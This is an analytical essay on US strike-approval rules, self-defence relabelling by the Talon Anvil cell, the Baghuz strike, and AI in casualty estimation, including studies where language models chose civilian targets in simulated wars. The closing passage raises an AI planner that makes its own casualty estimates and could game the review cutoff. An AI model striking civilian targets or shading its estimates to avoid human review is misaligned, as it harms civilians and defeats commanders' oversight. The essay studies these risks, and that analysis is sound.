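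Under the Standing Rules of Engagement, a unit may defend itself against a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) or demonstrated hostile intent (an imminent threat of attack). American forces may also protect designated partners, which is called collective self-defence in the rules.

The self-defence exemption is hard to fault in clear cases. In 2018 about 500 pro-government troops and Russian mercenaries attacked 40 American special operators near Deir al-Zour, in eastern Syria. Air strikes killed 200 to 300 of the attackers, and the Americans had no casualties. The orders apparently still went through the regional air operations centre in Qatar, so a unit can defend itself and keep other commands informed.

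### Talon Anvil and the stretching of self-defence

Talon Anvil was a secret American strike cell that picked targets in Syria between 2014 and 2019. Soldiers from the Army's Delta Force led the cell, which sometimes had fewer than 20 people and belonged to a special operations unit called Task Force 9. The New York Times revealed its methods in December 2021, largely from interviews with unnamed current and former personnel. Countercurrents' *Secret U.S. Drone Strikes Massacred Civilians in Syria Claims Report* (2021) reproduces most of the investigation.

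After the delegation of late 2016, the senior sergeant on shift in effect decided whether Task Force 9 would strike. The cell still had to identify the enemy and check for civilians before an offensive strike, which often meant flying a drone over the target for hours. A former member of the task force said the operators felt hobbled by these requirements. In early 2017 they began to describe nearly every strike as self-defence, which had far fewer restrictions. The classified rules of engagement included a warning against using self-defence to get round the limits on offensive strikes.

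Another former member explained the reasoning. If the cell could hit a fighter at the front line in self-defence, why not the same kind of fighter 10 or even 100 miles away, who might reach the front one day? But an attack that might happen one day is not imminent, and without that word the definition of hostile intent covers almost any enemy. By late 2018 about 80% of the air strikes that Task Force 9 called in claimed self-defence, according to The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021), although its soldiers were usually well behind the front. (Waldman and Paradis apply the 80% to all American sorties, which the original report doesn't support.)

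The clearest example is a March 2017 strike on Karama, a Syrian farming town. Allied troops planned to attack the area a week later, and the cell wanted to use all of a drone's weapons on targets there first. A former Air Force intelligence officer watched the video with his team before dawn and saw no movement. The cell had a tip that one building was an enemy training centre, plus signs of an enemy phone or radio somewhere in the neighbourhood. It ordered a self-defence strike without waiting for confirmation. Women and children then staggered out of the wreckage. The officer's team counted 23 people dead or severely wounded and 30 lightly wounded, very likely civilians.

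The military's account is different. A special operations official told the Times that the cell's strikes on the town killed 16 fighters and no civilians. The coalition had earlier acknowledged that one man was wounded, a block from the building the officer described. No outside group has investigated. Even if the military's account is correct, it is hard to see what imminent attack the bomb prevented in a sleeping town a week before the offensive.

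The same officer described a missile strike on three unarmed men carrying canvas bags in an olive grove near Manbij. But that strike took place in autumn 2016, a few months before the cell reportedly adopted the self-defence label, so it may be better evidence of poor judgement than of a way round the rules.

In another case, in 2017, a special operations unit directed three 2,000-pound bombs at the Tabqa Dam, an 18-storey structure on the Euphrates, although it was reportedly on the no-strike list. Analysts had concluded that any strike there should use only small munitions, to avoid a catastrophic flood. The operations centre in Qatar, which was supposed to direct the air war, learned of the attack only when it happened. Waldman and Paradis could not establish whether the unit had formally treated the attack as a dynamic strike or as self-defence.

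### The military's replies

Several current and former senior special operations officers denied that Talon Anvil had shown any widespread pattern of recklessness. Central Command declined to comment. A senior official with direct knowledge of the task force conceded that what counted as an imminent threat was extremely subjective, that the operators had broad authority to decide it, and that this sometimes led to bad strikes. He added that such cases were rare and that the task force removed people who showed poor judgement.

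General Townsend, the coalition commander at the time, attributed civilian deaths to "the misfortunes of war" and denied failing to take them seriously.

The most detailed defence is the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022), by Wes Bryant, the former strike controller who later spoke to The Intercept about Minab. It gives his personal view, not the Pentagon's. He argues that no fixed distance from the front makes a hostile force too far away to attack in self-defence, because gun trucks may be driving towards friendly troops from miles away and artillery may already have those troops in range. He says a car on a road would not qualify for such an attack without intelligence about who is in it. On the role of sergeants, he says a senior officer always gives final approval or delegates it to a subordinate commander.

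He is right about distance, and his gun trucks are a good example of an imminent threat. His third example, an enemy commander coordinating further attacks, is much closer to the reasoning the Times described, because most commanders in a war are planning some attack. His point about officers may also be compatible with the Times report, since an officer can hold formal authority while a sergeant makes the decision in practice.

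CIA officers working with the task force complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about its strikes. A former task force officer told the Times that the complaint covered about ten incidents in which the CIA officers alleged the task force knew civilians would die. He said the inspector general's report, which is still secret, found all the strikes legal. Even if that finding is correct, it doesn't show that the strikes were properly reviewed, since a lawful strike can skip a check that the rules of engagement required.

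The operators adopted the self-defence label after the decision had already moved down to their own strike room. This timing suggests that they were mainly trying to avoid hours of surveillance and checks for civilians, rather than senior generals. If so, a force could raise or lower the level of approval without much effect on this kind of evasion.

### The Baghuz strike

In March 2019 the last Islamic State fighters in Syria held a small camp beside the town of Baghuz, where there were also thousands of women and children. Just Security's *Centcom’s Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* (2021) prints Central Command's account of what happened there on 18 March, with critical notes by Ryan Goodman.

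According to Central Command, up to 200 fighters counter-attacked at about 4 a.m. and inflicted more than 30 casualties on the Syrian Democratic Forces, the main local ally of the United States. After 10 a.m. an allied position in danger of being overrun asked for air strikes. The allies reported that the area was clear of civilians, and the nearest American troops said they could see none. The strike cell's only remaining drone had a standard-definition camera, which showed none either. An American F-15 dropped three 500-pound bombs. (Central Command first described two of them as 2,000-pound bombs and later corrected itself.)

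A second drone, with a high-definition camera, was overhead. Its video went to the operations centre in Qatar, where staff could see a crowd of women and children sheltering by the river bank. The staff did not know a strike was coming, and the strike cell did not know about the drone. "We just dropped on 50 women and children," one analyst typed. Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer at the centre, reported a possible war crime to his superiors.

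After the Times published the story, Defense Secretary Austin ordered an independent review by General Michael Garrett, whose team went through 124 documents and 29 hours of video. According to the two-page public summary, U.S. Army Forces Command's *Executive Summary* (2022), Garrett found that the ground commander had acted within the defensive rules of engagement and the law of war. He also found that the commander had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the area and, through no fault of his own, had relied on data that was not fully accurate. Garrett criticised late reporting at several levels of command. VOA reported that nobody was disciplined.

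The casualty figures changed considerably. In November 2021 Central Command counted at least 16 fighters and 4 civilians killed, and could not classify more than 60 other casualties. By the following May the Pentagon was counting 52 enemies killed, 51 of them adult men, and still only 4 civilians, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action*. The Pentagon seems to have counted most of the unclassified casualties as fighters. Human Rights Watch complained of an "overly elastic definition of combatants", and CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war, said the Pentagon repeatedly failed to presume that people were civilians when their status was in doubt. The public summary doesn't explain how the reviewers decided who was a fighter.

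If Garrett is right, the commander used the self-defence exemption as its drafters intended. The Times' account of the high-definition video suggests otherwise, because the video reportedly showed only two or three armed men, who did not appear to be fighting. Nobody can settle this without the video, which the military has not released.

In either case, the exemption separated the officer making the decision from the people with the best view. If he had needed to send even a short request through Qatar, somebody there could have told him about the crowd. The military's first investigation led to two changes that could have much the same effect without a referral. Strike cells must now have high-definition video for similar strikes, and must check with any other coalition surveillance aircraft in the area. Goodman argues that by making these changes, the military in effect admitted that both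 precautions had been feasible, even in self-defence. That seems right about checking with other aircraft, which may take only a radio call. But a strict rule on video could lead to deaths if a position is about to fall and no drone with high-definition video is nearby.

### Allegations of falsification

Some witnesses describe conduct worse than a loose reading of the rules. Two people who worked with Talon Anvil said it had begun pointing drone cameras away from targets just before impact so that there would be no video of the result. Another Air Force officer, who reviewed dozens of the task force's strikes, often saw cameras jerk away at that moment and gradually came to think it was deliberate. The former intelligence officer said operators pushed analysts to report weapons that weren't there, and asked for a different analyst if the first refused.

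After Baghuz, Korsak raised concerns that the unit had added details to the strike log to justify a claim of self-defence. Gene Tate, who examined the case for the Pentagon's inspector general, said that one copy of a casualty report contained a legal opinion that the strike might have broken the law of war, and that the opinion was missing from another copy.

Garrett found no evidence that anyone had tried to conceal the Baghuz strike, and agreed with an earlier decision to close the main complaint as unsubstantiated. His review covered only that strike, so it doesn't resolve the allegations about the cameras, which describe a pattern over several years. Three witnesses to the same habit are hard to dismiss, but a crew might move a camera for innocent reasons, and only the stored footage could show how often it happened.

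None of these allegations involves a casualty estimate. A planner might lower an estimate to keep it just under a cutoff, but a unit that could skip the estimate by citing self-defence had little reason to falsify one.

### What happened to requests that went up

The best-known approval figure comes from Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who ran the air war in Iraq in 2003. He disclosed that commanders had proposed more than 50 strikes above the 30-death cutoff and that all were approved, according to *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002* (Gordon, 2003). Allied aircraft made about 20,000 strikes in the war, so roughly one in 400 went to Rumsfeld for approval.

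An unnamed Central Command official gave Human Rights Watch a rare description of what happened before the requests. Planners started with over 11,000 aimpoints. They threw many out and changed many others to reduce the expected harm. That left 24 to 28 targets with high estimates. They briefed these "all the way to Bush" and hit 20 of them.

This doesn't match Moseley's figure of more than 50. Moseley may have been counting strikes while the official counted targets, some of which needed several strikes, or the President may have seen only the most worrying cases. The official also didn't say how many of the 11,000 aimpoints had ever exceeded the cutoff, so nobody can work out what share of those survived. The four to eight targets that Bush heard about but the military never hit might have been refused, or they might have stopped mattering, since Baghdad fell within three weeks.

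General Austin's approvals look more like routine assent. Gersten told Defense Daily that "100 times out of 100" Austin answered his requests by telling him to do what he thought best. The number is a figure of speech, but the answer suggests that Austin was handing the judgement back to Gersten instead of making it himself.

Still, these were urgent calls, and slower requests may have received closer scrutiny. Gersten also presumably didn't wake a four-star general to request a strike he expected the general to reject.

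Refusals are harder to find, partly because a cancelled strike leaves no damage for reporters to examine. Some of the best evidence comes from Talon Anvil's own behaviour. Dave Philipps, one of the Times reporters, said in Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria* that the commander with approval authority too often "would say no or wait", and that the cell turned to self-defence for this reason. That is somewhat hard to reconcile with the report that a sergeant in the strike room was already making the decisions, unless different kinds of strike had different approvers. But people seldom go to much trouble to avoid a check that always leads to quick approval, though delay alone might have been enough of a motive.

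Other signs of restraint are ambiguous. Early in the war against Islamic State, when only high-ranking generals outside Delta Force could approve strikes, 74% of sorties returned without dropping a weapon, according to a RAND report that the Times cited. Some crews were probably waiting for permission, but others may have found nothing to hit. The Washington Times (2016) reported complaints that many buildings in Raqqa and Mosul were off limits because civilians lived there alongside fighters. That was a standing restriction, which would have stopped officers from requesting approval at all.

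Senior leaders also refuse attacks for reasons unrelated to civilians. In early 2001 General Wald, the commander who later had Mullah Omar in his sights, proposed a major attack on Iraq's air defences. The new Bush administration turned him down because it did not want a confrontation with Iraq then. Including such cases in a refusal rate would make review look more protective of civilians than it was.

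When presidents have reviewed strikes outside war zones, the military has often complained about delay, as it did under Biden. During Obama's presidency, the general in charge of American forces in Africa testified that he needed White House approval for any air strike. Counting outright refusals would be a poor way to judge this system, because when a president requires near certainty that no civilian will be hurt, officers know in advance which proposals will fail and have little reason to send them.

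Some restraint comes from people other than senior reviewers. A former American commander writes in War on the Rocks that he approved hundreds of strikes during the Mosul campaign and delayed any in which there was a sign of civilians, such as an unclear figure on a drone feed. He was the approver, so these delays did not require anyone to refer the strike to a superior. Pilots over Syria sometimes refused to drop bombs on doubtful targets in crowded areas for the Talon Anvil strike cell, and some members of the cell refused to take part in strikes. The analysts who argued with the cell over a secure phone had less success because they could object but, unlike a pilot, could not stop the strike.

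### Why a 100% approval rate proves little

Suppose the cutoff is 10 and planners at one headquarters develop 100 strikes, each with an estimate of 15 casualties. They redesign 60, lowering each estimate to 8, drop another 20, and submit the last 20 to their superior, who approves them all. The approval rate is 100%, yet the prospect of review has led planners to change or drop 80 strikes and reduced the expected casualties from 1,500 to 780.

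At a second headquarters, planners submit all 100 strikes unchanged and the superior approves every one. At a third, planners relabel 80 of the 100 as self-defence and submit the other 20, all of which the superior approves. All these numbers are invented.

| Headquarters | Redesigned | Dropped | Relabelled as self-defence | Submitted | Approved | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
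| First | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 780 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 1,500 |

The first and third headquarters each requested approval for 20 strikes and received it for all 20. One had nearly halved the expected harm and the other had not reduced it, but someone who saw only the requests could not tell which was which.

The 2003 figures have this problem. Rumsfeld approved all of the more than 50 requests he received. He may have signed whatever reached him, or planners may have worked hard to keep strikes off his desk, as the Central Command official's account suggests. That account is probably closer to the truth for targets that planners had studied for months before the war. We can infer much less from it about Gersten's urgent calls, which left little time to redesign a strike.

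A high refusal rate would also be ambiguous. The reviewer might be careful, or the planners might have become careless because they expected someone else to catch their mistakes.

Bryant quotes a 2018 Pentagon review of civilian casualties, which found that delegating strike approval "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties". If that is right, the senior officers had not been preventing many deaths. But Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the review, told the Times that the civilian casualty rate in Syria rose significantly every year that Talon Anvil operated, and was ten times the rate in similar operations in Afghanistan.

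Both statements can be true. Delegation might have had indirect effects, for example if officers closer to the fighting spent less time on surveillance. The comparison would also miss strikes that bypassed the normal approver on grounds of self-defence, because whether that approver is a general or a major doesn't affect them.

### Records that would tell deterrence from routine assent

To find out which headquarters a real one resembles, an investigator would have to start with strikes that planners considered, including those they never submitted. The most useful records would be:

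- every version of the casualty estimate, with the time and the reason for each change, so that a real change of weapon or hour stands out from a cosmetic shift of the aimpoint;
- a list of the strikes that planners dropped after the estimate exceeded the cutoff, and why;
- for each request, what the senior officer saw, how long he took, what he asked and whether he attached conditions;
- for each self-defence strike, which troops were in danger, how far away they were and how long the crew had watched the target before firing.

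Some of this probably exists already. The former intelligence officer said the chat logs, coordinates and video of the Karama strike are classified and stored on government servers. Records of why planners called off a strike are more likely to be missing, because nobody has to justify an attack that didn't happen.

Changes in the rules would provide another test. Suppose a commander who previously had to refer any strike with an estimate above zero to a superior is now allowed to approve estimates of up to 10 civilian deaths. If review had been deterring planners, they should redesign fewer strikes after the change, and more strikes with estimates between 1 and 10 should go ahead. If the superior had been approving everything, the same strikes should go ahead as before, but faster. Investigators would need to compare similar targets and check the share of strikes labelled self-defence. If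 that share jumps when the cutoff is lowered, while the fighting on the ground stays much the same, units are probably relabelling strikes to avoid review.

Waldman and Paradis propose automatic audits of strikes that skip the normal process. They think the present system is weak because a unit loses nothing by declaring every strike an act of self-defence. An audit could change that, and unlike a tally of approvals, it would cover strikes that nobody sent up for approval. But it would depend heavily on video, and RAND found that the coalition's casualty assessors received much less footage of self-defence strikes than of preplanned ones. If missing footage ended the inquiry, a unit would have a good reason to avoid filming its strikes, so auditors would have to require the unit to explain why there was no video.

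## AI in casualty estimation and strike approval

American forces now use software at most stages of a strike, from finding the target to giving the file to a commander, but not all of it is AI. The collateral damage method consists of written rules and tables, which a conventional program can apply without learning from data. AI is more useful for searching, such as finding a missile launcher in satellite images or signs that families have moved into an empty school.

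### From DCiDE to Maven

DCiDE, the armed services' collateral damage program, automated the existing method. The Pentagon later built it into the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine (DIEE) and told Defense Daily that this made the process more streamlined and automated. But faster calculation doesn't fix gaps in the method, such as its exclusion of secondary explosions.

Mike Howard, the Pentagon spokesman, said it was "generally not practical" to produce statistics on how well a single tool such as DIEE reduces civilian casualties, because so many other things affect casualties. Larry Lewis of CNA strongly disagreed, and said the differences between predicted and actual harm made such statistics necessary. They were partly answering different questions. Howard is probably right that nobody can easily isolate how many lives one program saves. Comparing its estimates with the casualties that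 followed is simpler, because it doesn't require knowing what would have happened without the program.

The Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. However, the 2003 war is a low standard for accuracy, since its 50 time-sensitive attacks on Iraqi leaders killed none of them.

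*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes tools for finding civilians that Palantir's engineers have also demonstrated. One, the Collateral Concern Check, searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places. It always searches the no-strike list, and users choose the other data, the size of the circle and how many times to repeat the check. Another, Target Workbench, can use AI to look for civilians in photographs, videos, social media posts and aid workers' reports. A targeting officer confirms or rejects each detection.

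These tools could help with passers-by, whom the standard method mostly ignores. But whether they find civilians depends heavily on the settings, because a small search radius and a short list of sources will turn up fewer. If a tool finds a school, someone still has to work out how many people are inside and what the bomb would do to them.

Athena AI, an Australian system, is meant to help with moving targets, such as a car driving through a town, where the people and buildings at risk change constantly. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* that the software looks for non-combatants, protected symbols, injuries and signs of surrender, and alerts the operator when a person or object must not be attacked. It also displays the probability of blast damage. Several of these writers helped develop Athena AI, and their article gives no error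 rates.

Other programs help plan attacks. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft to build Thunderforge, a prototype that uses large language models to draft plans and orders and to wargame courses of action. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists Maven among the systems that use language models to suggest courses of action, but a table in the paper marks that use as "inferred".

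| Step | Software | What it does | Basis for the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Maven | Detects objects and combines intelligence | Academic and press accounts |
| Planning the attack | Thunderforge | Drafts plans and compares options | Pentagon descriptions of a prototype |
| Finding civilians nearby | Collateral Concern Check, Target Workbench | Searches lists, images and reports | Company demonstration |
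| Estimating casualties | DCiDE, then DIEE | Automates the collateral damage method | Pentagon statements |
| Getting a decision | Maven | Sends information to senior commanders | Press accounts |
| Assessing harm afterwards | A data platform, cancelled in 2025 | Would have stored records of civilian harm | Pentagon reports |

Public information is scarcest on approvals. A program that calculates a casualty estimate could easily compare it with a cutoff and forward the file to the right officer. No public evidence shows that any American system does this or approves strikes by itself.

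### AI in the 2026 Iran campaign

Almost everything known about AI in the Iran campaign comes from the press. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Bloomberg report from the first week of the war, write that US Central Command used Maven extensively. Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days to reach them, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. The advocacy group ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) relies on a Washington Post report from the same week. Küsters and Conradie go further in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (2026), saying that language models were part of the military's workflow in Iran.

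According to these accounts, AI sped up targeting, but they don't show whether it produced or changed any casualty estimates, or how long commanders spent on each file. The number of targets doesn't show this either, because the United States might have attacked many of them without Maven, only more slowly.

Official statements give little information about the results. In May 2026 the top American commander for the war dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). If the military has no way to check such reports, it can't know how often its estimates in Iran were right, whether people or software made them.

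### The Pentagon's AI assistant

The best-documented American use of AI to protect civilians is a language-model assistant. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes the assistant, a prototype that helps staff analyse information about civilians during operations. The centre built it by adding its own guidance and reference material to AskSage, an AI platform the Army already used. The centre and an industry partner then tried it inside Maven during Scarlet Dragon, an exercise run by the 18th Airborne Corps.

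In the exercise, the corps's civil affairs staff validated information about civilians in 97% less time. Three other corps asked for improved versions. But the report gives no figure for accuracy, so it is unclear whether the staff also let more mistakes through.

In a press article, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, Turse (2026) wrote that the centre had developed the assistant "to accelerate assessments", which in this field usually means inquiries into whether a strike harmed civilians. The official report instead describes the assistant as working with data on civilians during operations, which could inform a decision before a strike. It doesn't say that the assistant is used to judge reports of harm afterwards.

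Turse's claim about the timing is better supported. The centre developed the assistant in the same year that the Pentagon cut most of the centre's staff and stopped work on the planned database of civilian harm. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that, as of February 2025, the database had been on track for first use that October. The centre has since looked for a substitute among existing systems.

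Losing the database probably matters more for AI than gaining the assistant. A program would need reliable records of who was hurt in thousands of past strikes to learn to predict civilian casualties. A study that the centre commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, recommended using AI to analyse data on civilian harm in large wars, which would also require someone to collect the data first.

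### Language models in simulated wars

Drinkall tested how language models choose targets when nobody reviews their decisions. Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by the same model, in an air war lasting 14 turns. On each turn a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30. Half were military strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as ports and railway stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, ten in each of three regions.

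| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Such strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Deliberately attacking a hospital or a refugee camp is plainly unlawful, so any such strike is alarming. But even the worst model attacked far fewer civilian targets than random choice would have produced. The six countries together could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, and random choices would have included about 42 attacks on civilian targets.

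Drinkall also measured the casualties implied by the models' choices. Each dual-use or civilian target has a fixed value, the average civilian toll of three real attacks on similar places. A bridge counts as 5, a railway station as 30 and a residential city as 221. The average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

The models chose civilian targets more often in later turns, which may be the main reason the average rose. Ten strikes on bridges have an average value of 5, and one more strike on a residential city raises it to about 25. The rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models accepted more harm from each kind of attack. In the experiment, the models also didn't have to estimate casualties or obey a cutoff.

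As Drinkall acknowledges, offering so many strikes may have encouraged violence, and no human players took part for comparison. The three models are also well behind those available in late 2026. Their percentages shouldn't be applied to newer models or to versions that a military has adapted. The finding most likely to last is that models differ considerably in the same situation, so replacing one with another could change which targets a planning system suggests.

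The second test, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), asked 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions from official texts, and people checked them. Scores ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Guessing among the three options would give about 33%.

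One question describes an attack that is likely to cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a significant military advantage. The right answer states the rules on proportionality and precautions. A model can choose it by recognising those rules, without deciding whether 15 casualties would be excessive, as a commander would have to.

GPT-4o tied for first place in the exam but chose civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The two tests differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but the results suggest that how well a model answers questions about the rules is a poor guide to how it will act over a long simulated war.

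The exam also provides little information about current models, since most of the models tested were old, small or both. The newer GPT-5 Mini scored 94.3%, slightly below GPT-4o, but scores this close to the maximum barely distinguish good models from one another. Johns and colleagues also counted every refusal to answer as a failure. That makes sense for a tool that soldiers depend on in an emergency, but refusing a question about whom to attack at least leaves the decision with a person.

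### Whether people correct AI advice

Many critics expect officers to approve whatever a computer recommends, a tendency called automation bias. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Either tendency can lead to civilian deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result.

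The largest recent study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when expected collateral damage was high. It disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the researchers found no sign of automation bias.

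These results are encouraging because people were most cautious when the most civilians were at risk. But the results don't show that people caught the system's mistakes. The experiments compared approval rates, and a group that approves fewer strikes may be rejecting good ones as well as bad ones. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The abstract that Schneier (2026) posted in *AI for Military Support* suggests that adding explanations to the software might make officers think harder, but the explanations also reduced participants' reluctance to strike.

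Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people with some university education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

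Across all the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Military training may explain the difference, though the cadets also knew more about AI and did better in the practice rounds.

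Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is doubtful. The cadets did 1,180 easy trials, and about 44% of these, or roughly 519, came with AI advice. The researchers' calculation uses 516 trials, so it seems to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who had no reason to change the answer. If so, the true rejection rate was much lower.

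An earlier study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), found far more deference. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember how it had been marked before deciding whether to fire a missile. A robot gave a random opinion. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their minds in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 54%, little better than chance.

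| Study | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Box Warfare | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Partly, when given more detail | Less willing to approve strikes on AI advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Yes, in the easier trials | Followed wrong AI advice in 8.3% and 18.2% of cases |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 people in the first experiment | No | Gave way to random advice in 58.3% of disagreements |

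The most plausible reason the results differ is that Kahn's cadets could check the advice by comparing the wings and tail with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of an image shown for 0.65 seconds. The participants in Holbrook's study who changed their minds had also been less confident to begin with.

A casualty estimate is closer to Holbrook's task. A commander who sees an estimate of eight usually can't count the people in the building himself. He might be suspicious of an AI system's recommendation to strike but accept its estimate of who is inside, because he has nothing to compare it with. None of the three studies tested this, and none took place under the pressure and fatigue of war. In Gaza, officers reportedly spent only seconds on each name that Lavender supplied, although Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong.

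People also can't correct what they don't see. A War on the Rocks article from January 2026 argues that AI can narrow a commander's options before he knows there was a choice. For example, if the software has already dropped the plan to wait until nightfall, even a careful commander may compare the remaining plans and never consider waiting.

### Fresher data and faster strikes

The case for AI starts from the fact that current estimates can rely on outdated population figures. Garlasco has worked with an American university on using mobile phone data to show when people were in a target area. Palantir's engineers similarly argue for combining the no-strike list, which can be out of date, with phone locations and recent photographs. If a family has moved into a warehouse, last week's video is better evidence than a ten-year-old census.

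New data can also mislead, as Israel's phone-based estimates in Gaza showed. The software's warnings help only if someone acts on them, and officials reportedly failed to do so before the Minab school strike.

If software finds the relevant photographs in three minutes instead of 100, a commander could use the time saved to question the estimate, so faster software doesn't have to lead to hasty decisions. Deptula, the retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2015 planners could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target in Syria. He blamed the demand for certainty that no civilian would be hurt. Better information might have shortened some of those delays without putting anyone at greater risk.

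The worry is that forces will use the time AI saves to attack more targets. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that short decision cycles and large numbers of targets leave less room for careful review. Human Rights Watch (2026) warns that commanders may come to treat a statistical output as a legal judgement. Shereshevsky, whose experiment found no automation bias, considers the pace and scale of targeting the more serious danger. In his example, a human team finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. If a commander spent half an hour on each target, reviewing the human team's targets would take 50 hours a year, while reviewing the AI system's would take 25 hours a day.

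Even a real improvement in the estimates might not reduce total harm. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes that kill two civilians each on average. If better data halve that average but faster targeting triples the number of strikes, civilian deaths rise from 200 to 300. The extra strikes might shorten the war and save lives later, as Deptula would probably argue, but the estimates alone can't show that.

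Deptula doubts that these tools would be useful in a war with China, where he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day and thinks many would be far from civilians. Lauren Spink of CIVIC sees a tension between the speed AI offers and the need to study who lives near a target. She still thinks AI could help armed forces harm fewer civilians, for example by modelling how local building materials would stand up to a blast.

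The concern about speed is better supported than the promise of better estimates, though neither has been properly tested in war. Reporters have described how much faster targeting became in Iran, and the Pentagon has published a time saving from an exercise. No public evidence shows that AI has made casualty estimates more accurate in any war. No one has published how long American commanders spent on each AI-assisted strike, how often they changed an estimate, or how many files they sent back.

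## Whether casualty tiers suit AI-run militaries

In an AI-run military, AI systems would do most of the planning, estimating and execution, and people would make only selected decisions. The Pentagon is already reorganising for more autonomous forces. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and about two months later *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the timetable for setting it up.

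An AI-run military would need a rule for choosing which decisions reach a person, and casualty tiers are an obvious candidate because armed forces have already used them in several wars. But American commanders were still supposed to judge whether strikes below the cutoff were proportionate, whereas in an AI-run military there might be no human judging those strikes.

### What tiers could offer

The best argument for tiers is that people can't review every strike. Suppose an AI-run force plans 10,000 strikes. The casualty estimate is zero for 9,000 of them, 4 for another 900 and 10 for the other 100. Reviewing them all at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours. If commanders reviewed only strikes with estimates above 5, they would review 100 strikes in 50 hours. Those strikes account for 1,000 of the 4,600 expected casualties, so each hour of review would cover 20 expected casualties, compared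 with about one if the strikes were picked at random.

Political leaders can also choose a cutoff before a war, when they have time to argue about it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure a risk and society's decision-makers should judge how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over that judgement and justify lower safety standards by citing an arms race with China.

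A cutoff fits Starr's division of labour fairly well, because specialists can build the estimating software and a minister can pick the number. The fit is imperfect because people near a target, unlike those near a nuclear power station, usually can't vote in the country that sets the cutoff.

Software would also apply the rule the same way on the thirtieth night of a campaign as on the first. It could log every version of an estimate and every change of aimpoint with very little effort, giving investigators records that human headquarters may not keep.

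### When the planner also makes the estimate

In an AI-run force, one system might choose the target, design the attack, estimate the casualties and request approval if the estimate is too high. This process could go wrong even if nobody programmed the system to cheat.

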